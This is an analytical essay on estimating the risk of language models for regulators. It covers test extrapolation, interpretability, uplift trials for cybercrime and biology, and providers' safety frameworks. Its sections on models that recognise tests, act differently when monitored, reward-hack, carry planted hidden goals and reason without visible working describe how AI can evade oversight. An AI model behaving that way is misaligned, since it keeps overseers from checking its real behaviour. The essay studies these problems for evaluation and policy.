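Car safety rules rely on extending results from a few tested speeds to others. Regulators crash a car at a few set speeds, mostly 56 km/h in the United States. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains why so few tests are enough. Force is mass times acceleration, and a slower car decelerates less violently when it hits something, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30 km/h.

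The theory has to include everything that matters, though. In the 1990s, airbags killed children and small adults in low-speed American crashes that they would probably have survived otherwise. The physics of the collision was right, but it didn't account for the danger of an airbag inflating with great force even in a minor crash. Because investigators understood this mechanism, regulators knew what to test next and added dummies the size of children and small women.

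Knowing the mechanism can also reveal behaviour that tests are very unlikely to trigger. Suppose a model has a fault that appears only when a prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. If each of 3,000 test prompts includes a random eight-digit number, the chance of finding the fault is about three in 100,000. Someone who could read the model's weights might find it without guessing the number.

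Researchers can already learn a little about a model's risks by examining its internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons (individual units) of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. They also tested methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead. This matters for a risk estimate because a model that has lost its knowledge of hacking may get the same test score as one that still has the knowledge but can't use it, and somebody might restore the second model's access.

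Knowing the mechanism behind several failures can also show whether they have the same cause. Suppose a provider finds 20 harmful answers in 10,000 tests and fixes whatever caused them. If each answer had a separate cause, the Good-Turing method puts the chance that the next test reveals a new fault at 20 in 10,000, so the repairs have hardly improved the model. If all 20 had a single cause, the tests found no other faults, and the rule of three puts the remaining failure rate at no more than three in 10,000. The provider needs to know the causes to tell which estimate applies, because the test results are the same in both cases.

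Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing its task, may be an example. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating. If the same signal appears in many kinds of cheating, those kinds may have a common cause. But the signal could also be a by-product, in which case removing it would not stop the cheating.

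### The causal-model argument

Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators can't treat language models like cars, because no theory connects a model's answers to tested questions with its answers to new ones. In their example, a regulator tests a talking toy with six requests, and the toy refuses the three dangerous ones and accepts the three harmless ones. But the word "help" appears in all of the dangerous requests and none of the harmless ones. The toy may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. If so, it would answer a demand for bomb-making instructions that didn't include it.

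The three dangerous requests also all contain the word "bomb", so the results fit at least three rules: refuse "help", refuse "bomb", or refuse what is dangerous. A toy model following the second rule would pass further tests about bombs but answer a dangerous question about poisons. Researchers have found similar shortcuts in real systems. One model tended to answer yes to any question containing "Do you see a".

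Stanovsky and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that nobody can currently know whether a test of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. A random sample of the questions children really ask the toy gives an upper bound on its failure rate for such questions, whichever rule the toy follows, because the rule of three requires no assumptions about causes. Their reply is that developers keep changing a model until it passes. If a developer tries 20 unsafe versions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. But the developer can correct for this by testing the chosen version once more on new questions.

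Their argument is much stronger for questions unlike any in the sample, where the statistics give no guarantee and a theory would be needed. It also doesn't require a perfect theory. They accept that approved drugs have unexplained side effects and ask only that regulators use the best causal theory available, but they think deep learning has no such theory.

A mathematical proof that a model refuses every harmful request would make sampling unnecessary. But Stanovsky and colleagues point out that even checking that a model always starts a sentence with a capital letter is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A safety proof would also require a mathematical definition of a harmful request, which is much harder to write than a definition of a capital letter.

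### Interpretability in late 2026

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team tried to break models into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

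One of the more practical tools turns a model's internal activity into ordinary language. At any point, a model's state is a long list of numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe such a list in words and another copy to reconstruct the list from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the model's state. But it doesn't directly reward truth or clarity, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader. According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, although they aren't reliable enough to be a primary defence.

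Other researchers have become more optimistic about interpreting individual neurons. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and examples like this persuaded much of the field that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In 2023 an OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early examples. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

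Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs elsewhere in the model, which gives better evidence than a plausible description alone.

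Plausible explanations are easy to produce, even when they are wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in AI. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. They want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. A provider would need to know that uncertainty before it could use an explanation in a risk estimate.

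### From neurons to a probability of harm

Even if Cammarata is right, understanding neurons is far from enough to calculate a probability of harm. Suppose a harmful answer depends on 20 neurons, and researchers have a 90 per cent chance of understanding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they understand all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. A partial explanation might be enough, but researchers would have to know that the neurons they didn't understand didn't matter.

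The number of neurons involved in a prediction also grows with the size of the model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons per token 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. So a full explanation of any one prediction gets longer as the models grow.

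Descriptions of neurons also share a weakness with safety tests, because researchers base them on a limited set of texts and can miss rare cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Anyone who had seen only the common cases would have labelled the neuron confidently and missed this second role, which may be the one that matters for a safety estimate.

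A neuron that researchers understand is not always the best detector of harmful text. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected it less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, even though such classifiers may provide no explanation. A provider can measure how often a classifier misses harmful text and use that error rate in its risk estimate, as it can with Anthropic's monitors.

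The neuron research could eventually give researchers a reason to trust or reject an extrapolation. Jones and colleagues, for example, forecast rare failures by extending a straight line that nobody can check before release. If researchers knew which internal process produced the harmful answers, they might be able to tell whether some rare input could activate it much more strongly. Neither Lindsey's tools nor Cammarata's neuron research currently lets them do this for a whole model.

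### Models that recognise tests

A test result is also weak evidence about ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Test scenarios are often artificial. A scenario might, for example, have a new employee find the company's secrets in an open folder, along with a note that nobody is watching.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests but recognises 99 per cent of them as tests, and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 30 give evidence of its ordinary behaviour. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in ten instead of one in 1,000. Running another 3,000 tests of the same kind would add only 30 useful ones, and the tester might not know which they were. This is a worst case, because a model may recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

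There is good evidence that models can recognise a test without writing that they have. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although its written output never mentioned this. They confirmed the findings with independent methods, but they present them as case studies, so a tester can't use them to estimate how many results to discard. Models also sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether somebody is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research.

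Even incomplete interpretability can help here. Nanda cites Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. A tester could use it to weaken the internal signs that the model recognises a test, then repeat the test. If failures rose from zero to 30 in 3,000, the original bound would be unsafe to use. If they stayed at zero, the bound would be more credible, though not certain, because steering may miss some forms of recognition or change other behaviour.

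The tools for finding hidden behaviour may also work better in trials than they will in practice. Taylor, an AISI researcher giving a personal view, thinks that auditors can usually find the goals that researchers deliberately hide in models, if the models are aware of those goals. But Taylor suspects that auditing is easier now than it will be in future, when models may be better at recognising their situation and undermining oversight.

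### Reasoning that no longer appears in writing

Testers have had a simpler way to find out why a model passed. They can read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text can be revealing because developers reward the final answer during reinforcement learning and don't directly supervise the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore include things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

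A model's written reasoning helps a tester extend a result to untested cases. Suppose a model refuses to help with a fraud. Without the reasoning, the tester can't tell why it refused. If the model has written that the fraud would ruin the victim, the tester has some reason to expect refusals in similar cases, but much less if it has written that the request looks like a test.

OpenAI earlier described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.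 In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

Lindsey reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2, so it isn't limited to one company. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pre-training. If that continues, providers may find it hard to make models more capable without losing some of this evidence.

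AISI's finding makes the same test results less informative, so an assessor would have to widen the range around the risk estimate. It doesn't by itself make harm more probable, and it doesn't show that models are hiding motives, which is different from solving a mathematics problem silently. AISI says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, which makes it hard to say how much wider the range should be.

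### Medicines without a known mechanism

Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. If a regulator can approve a drug based on trials, without fully understanding how it works, perhaps it can approve a language model in the same way.

Stanovsky and colleagues answer that drug trials do rely on theory. Researchers select patients by traits that biology suggests will matter, such as body weight, so that the results apply to similar patients later. That is true, but it requires much less than knowing how the drug works. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to groups at random, so a sufficiently large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug, whatever its mechanism. If none of 3,000 treated patients suffers liver failure, the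 rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the rate for patients like them.

Providers can meet some of the conditions that make such trials informative, but not all of them.

| Condition | Medicines | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Later users resemble those in the test | Mostly, if the trial recruits well | For a narrow product with known customers, but not for attackers or new uses |
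| The product doesn't change | Yes | Only if the provider freezes the model, its instructions and its tools |
| The product behaves the same way outside the test | Yes | Not if the model recognises tests and reacts to them |
| One person's harm doesn't make other people's more likely | Usually | No, because one person can publish a jailbreak for everyone |

Providers can easily run a randomized trial by giving a new version to a random half of their users and comparing the results. For the refund bot, such a trial could be as convincing as a trial of a headache pill. It wouldn't be as convincing for a general-purpose model, because the provider can't predict who will use it later or what they will ask.

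Thalidomide shows how serious the first condition is. Doctors prescribed the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. Stanovsky and colleagues treat this as a case where advance regulation failed because it lacked proper scientific measurement. But the drug's later history also supports the objection. American regulators approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy. Researchers didn't identify the main protein behind the birth defects until 2010. Regulators could manage the danger without knowing the mechanism because they knew who was at risk and could keep the drug from them. The provider of a general-purpose model often can't identify the dangerous condition in advance, and if it has published the weights, it can't control who uses the model either.

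### When field data can replace an explanation

Drug regulators also keep collecting reports after approval, because trials are too small to reveal very rare side effects. Providers can collect far more data. With a billion queries a day, a provider could estimate even a one-in-a-billion failure rate quite well within a few months, provided someone noticed the failures.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a case in which users noticed a fault that OpenAI's tests before release had missed. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions, which became apparent only from users' reports. Goodfire, which has an interest in the conclusion, uses the case to argue for looking inside models. The case supports using field data at least as strongly, since users noticed the fault without knowing its mechanism. But their reports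 came after release, when the law had already required a judgment.

Interpretability is therefore helpful but not necessary for estimating the risk of frequent, recoverable failures, because enough field data can replace it. Those data are much less useful for the next model, unless the provider has some reason to think it will fail in the same ways, such as evidence that both models use the same internal process. A provider can't wait for field data on a disaster that has never happened or a fault that appears only outside tests. It needs some other basis for extending its test results, and knowledge of the mechanism is the most direct one. Diab's premise about interpretability is right for these cases, which include the harms that worry regulators most.

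## Estimating harm in the world from what a model can do

Even a test that revealed everything a model can do would leave most of a risk estimate unfinished, because the risk also depends on what people do with the model. Nobody can observe that before release, but other industries have estimated risks under similar conditions. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study estimated the probability of a reactor meltdown, using the kind of failure tree that Weinberg distrusted. Several groups now want to estimate AI risks in a similar way, which would give signatories of the EU's Code of Practice a method for the estimates they have to make.

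### From a benchmark score to yearly losses

The most fully worked-out method comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risks. Murray and colleagues developed it on cybercrime and describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, which they narrow down by looking for attacks that are plausible, common in the past or likely to benefit from AI.
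2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage when all of them do.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers without useful AI, from incident reports, statistics and past cases.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. This change is the uplift.
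6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

The fifth step links the test to the harm. For example, the experts might be asked to imagine that a certain coding task is the hardest an AI system can solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal gang using that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their answers. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve relating test results to probabilities. A provider could run the benchmark on an unreleased model and read the probability off the curve, which is the kind of advance estimate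 Diab doubts anyone can make. However, the points on the curve are opinions about hypothetical AI systems, and none of them has been measured.

Murray and colleagues checked whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers in the third step. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a reviewer who notices only 37 per cent of errors would still catch all three one time in twenty.

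### Nine scenarios for cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateurs who send phishing emails to state hackers who steal secrets. It uses two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. For each scenario, the paper compares the expected yearly losses without AI, with the best AI of autumn 2025, and with an imagined AI that could do every task in both benchmarks.

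The best AI of the time raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and the imagined one raised them further. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, largely because of who did the estimating. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and each had to make 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such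 as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Some of the results look doubtful for other reasons. The largest increase in estimated risk with existing AI was for phishing, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which alone can lower an average.

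Suppose an analyst's best guess for the damage from an attack is $1 million, and the analyst is 90 per cent confident that it is right to within a factor of ten either way. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a log-normal distribution), the expected damage is about $2.7 million, because the possible values extend much further above $1 million than below it. If the analyst narrows the 90 per cent range to a factor of three, the expected damage falls to about $1.25 million, even though the best guess and the attack itself are unchanged.

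The study also estimates a different risk from the one that must be assessed under the law. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't respond to it, so their results are closer to inherent risk than to residual risk. They suggest multiplying these results by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but undiscovered jailbreaks make that chance hard to estimate.

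### How errors multiply

Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain, and how much more depends on whether the errors tend to go in the same direction. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 200 gangs each make five attempts a year, that one attempt in ten gets into the target's network, that one intrusion in five succeeds in extorting money, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is

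200 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × $500,000 = $10 million

Suppose also that analysts are 90 per cent confident of each of the five factors to within a factor of three either way, and that the errors are log-normal. If the errors are independent, some factors will probably be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The result is then accurate to within a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all the errors run together, nothing cancels and the factor is 3^5, or 243. When every pair of errors has the same correlation *ρ*, the general formula is

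3^√(5 + 20*ρ*)

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy either way | 90 per cent range for the yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A factor of 12 | $860,000 to $117 million |
| 0.2 | A factor of 27 | $370,000 to $270 million |
| 0.5 | A factor of 70 | $140,000 to $700 million |
| 1 | A factor of 243 | $41,000 to $2.4 billion |

The average loss is also higher than the $10 million an assessor would get by multiplying the best guesses. It is about $30 million, or three times as high, if the errors are independent, and about $74 million, or roughly seven times as high, if they have a correlation of 0.2.

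Estimates this rough can still settle some decisions. If a regulator tolerated losses of up to $5 billion a year, every row of the table would lead to the same decision. But if the limit were $50 million, even the first row would leave a 14 per cent chance that the true losses were higher. So Diab's argument holds for risks near the limit, but it is too strong if it means that a number has to be precise to be useful.

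The first row is probably too optimistic for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, an assumption that is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating the correlations is laborious because each pair of factors needs its own estimate, and going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45.

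Murray and colleagues allow for some of this. They tie the factors to the same benchmark results, and each run of their simulation uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about every factor, the whole run reflects that. But they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. They also point out that if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, every estimate based on the test results will be too low. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others.

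### Wide bands and invented disasters

One response to all this uncertainty is to use coarser numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, which descend by orders of magnitude from odds of 1:10 or better to odds of less than one in a trillion. Assessors also choose one of six levels of severity, and a table converts the two into a risk level from 0 to 9. To find the likelihood, they break the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example:

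P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

If the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02, their product would be one in 10,000. Testing the model helps mainly to estimate the first, because the second depends on what people want and the third on how well society defends itself.

Wide bands convey an estimate's precision more accurately, but the way assessors combine them matters too. When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons and then keep the highest well-supported estimate, which guards against complacency. But when several scenarios belong to the same group, the summary shows only the highest risk level among them, which can understate the group's combined risk. Suppose a group contains 100 independent, equally severe scenarios, each with a one in 10,000 chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens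 is about one in 100, but the summary would show the level for one in 10,000. The full results list every scenario, so a careful reader could notice the problem.

Neither method helps with disasters that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues favour scenarios with precedents and argue that entirely new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible for ordinary cybercrime but much less so for catastrophes. If, as Jackson and colleagues conclude, many current methods in effect give lower bounds on risk, those methods can show that a model is too dangerous to release but not that it is safe enough.

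*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to shorten the list of unimagined disasters. One team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost, and the two groups repeat the process regularly. The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* disasters happen in a given period and cost *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total loss is

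*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

In the simplest version, the average yearly loss is the expected number of disasters per year times their average cost. A disaster expected once in 200 years that would cost $2 billion adds $10 million to the average yearly loss. An insurer who counted only past disasters would leave it out if it had not happened yet.

The proposal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. Under a federal programme, insurers have had to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the southwest. This shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an attack that has never happened. It is weaker evidence that they can estimate how often such attacks will happen, because they did not have to estimate how likely the bombing was.

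Detailed stories can also distort judgments of probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the people who write the scenarios independent of the underwriters who price them. This should help, but the underwriters still have to read the scenarios, and the details could still sway their estimates.

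### Trials with novices

Experts on cybercrime can consult decades of records of breaches and software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that nothing comparable exists for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about events that have never occurred. Researchers can replace some of that guesswork with controlled trials, in which they give some people AI and others only the internet and compare how well they do.

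*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the two groups. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

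Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to rule out that AI helped. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. By the usual standards, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

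Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling the results of all five tasks, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Over the eight weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while the people who had it became less impressed. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource.

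AI of the same period made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult written and programming problems in biology. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The study was smaller than the laboratory trial and only partly randomized. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people who had scientific training and could program, while another ten without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions.

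An assessor who used the uplift figure from the screen-based study would estimate a risk about three times as high as one who used the laboratory figure. The laboratory figure seems better for the hands-on steps, because the tasks in that study were closer to what an attacker would have to do. But it may already be out of date, because providers have since released much more capable models. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI often scored higher on its own than novices did with its help, so people who learn to use it better may gain more from the same model.

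Even a perfect trial would supply only one or two of the factors in a risk model, because it measures only how much AI helps a willing volunteer.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Some researchers ask experts to judge the whole chain of events at once. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

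Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. Later testing indicated that a model had reached it in April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk at the time was about five times what they had estimated. But the test took place on paper, and the laboratory trial that summer found that AI of that generation helped novices only modestly. The experts may have been wrong both about how soon AI would pass the test and about how much passing it would matter.

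A single probability also leaves out how bad the outcome could be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. For each type of risk, they spread their probabilities over levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic, for a five-year period and under two scenarios. This is closer to what the law's definition of risk requires, but severity is hard to divide neatly into levels. The scale counts financial losses of $100 million to $10 billion as severe and losses from $100 billion as catastrophic, so a loss of $50 billion is neither.

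### Capability scores and actual harm

Jackson and colleagues call capabilities a source of risk, but a change in capability doesn't translate directly into a change in harm. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

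The model's successes fell by about a tenth, but its failures doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, so the same change can look small or large. Neither figure gives a probability of harm before or after the change. Harm might fall sharply if the model can no longer do something that attackers need and can't get elsewhere, but it might not fall at all if they can easily do it another way. Moonshot has since published the weights, so attackers can try to train the missing skills back in.

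The second case concerns the supply of software flaws that attackers could use. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

The first figure alone could suggest a disaster, and the second could suggest that nothing had changed. Together they imply that the number of exploited flaws rose from under 700 to about 1,400. This increase doesn't measure harm, because an exploited flaw may affect a few computers or millions. It is also hard to know how much of the increase is due to AI, because, as Jackson and colleagues note, the usual databases of flaws don't record whether AI played a part.

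### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Uplift is always measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose an attack succeeds 2 per cent of the time without AI, 5 per cent with models already on the market and 5.5 per cent with a new one. The new model makes success 2.75 times as likely as it is without AI, but only 1.1 times as likely as it is with existing models.

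Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. The comparison with existing models shows how much harm one provider would prevent by withholding its model if the others stayed available. That is relevant to the provider's decision, but a regulator who relied on it could miss most of the harm. If five companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, even though the five together caused the whole increase in harm.

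Comparing a model with no AI avoids this problem, but data on what people do without AI are disappearing. Murray and colleagues could build their baseline from reports covering the past two or three years, when few attackers got much help from AI. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, including criminals' work, Jackson and colleagues expect that only trials with recruited volunteers will show what people can do without it.

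For a new kind of attack, the baseline may be zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers who target the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If none has tried before, the assessor can't multiply the past number of attempts to get the new one, and has to estimate the absolute number without past attempts to work from.

### Whether the numbers can be corrected

Critics of these methods worry about false precision. A detailed model with dozens of factors can look more reliable than a simple guess even if every factor is a guess. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justify so much detail. When language models are used as experts, they may also share the blind spots of the models they are assessing.

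Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let people see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together. Their own study supports this. The human and simulated experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but disagreed about quantities, so finding out how many attackers there are would be more useful than further debating how often each step works. If the experts had only called the risk "high", they might never have discovered this disagreement.

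Several rough models can also support the same decision even when their totals differ. Suppose one estimates yearly losses at $20 million and another at $2 billion, but in both, better login security would prevent twice as much damage as better staff training. A company can act on that comparison without knowing which total is right, but it doesn't help a provider that has to decide whether the total is acceptable.

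The Reactor Safety Study broke the risk of a reactor accident into parts and found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more than engineers had assumed. This was useful, since both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But a 1978 review concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and its estimate of the overall probability deserved much less trust than it first received.

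Correcting the estimates also requires outcomes to compare them with, and cybercrime provides these fairly quickly. One of Murray and colleagues' risk models predicts that once AI can solve every BountyBench task, each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal the victim's data. They expect the increase to be large enough for security firms to notice, and if it doesn't appear, they will have to revise the estimates. Defences and AI both keep changing, which makes the result harder to interpret, but this test could still show within a few years whether the method works.

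Nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophic epidemic in this way. Consider the two yearly probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 0.3 and 1.5 per cent. After *n* years without such an epidemic, the evidence favours the lower figure over the higher one by a factor of

(0.997 / 0.985)^*n*

This factor takes about 250 years to reach 20, and the AI will have been obsolete for most of that time. Researchers can still test parts of the estimate. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skills, and a larger trial with current models would narrow the range for that factor. Experts would still have to judge how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die.

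## What providers and outside auditors have been able to show

As of December 2026, no provider of a leading language model appears to have published a figure for the residual risk of a model it has released, and no outside auditor has supplied one. They may be unable to produce one, as Diab's argument implies, but it is also possible that providers know more than they publish and that auditors lack the access they would need. The reason matters for regulation because more research won't reveal a figure that a company is withholding, and a disclosure law helps only if someone has a figure to disclose.

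### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

After a summit on AI safety in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will handle catastrophic risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of a dangerous capability. OpenAI doesn't release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. An outsider with access to the model can check whether it has reached a level. But OpenAI considers the residual risk only at the next step, when it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and an outsider can't check that decision without knowing how much risk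 OpenAI would accept.

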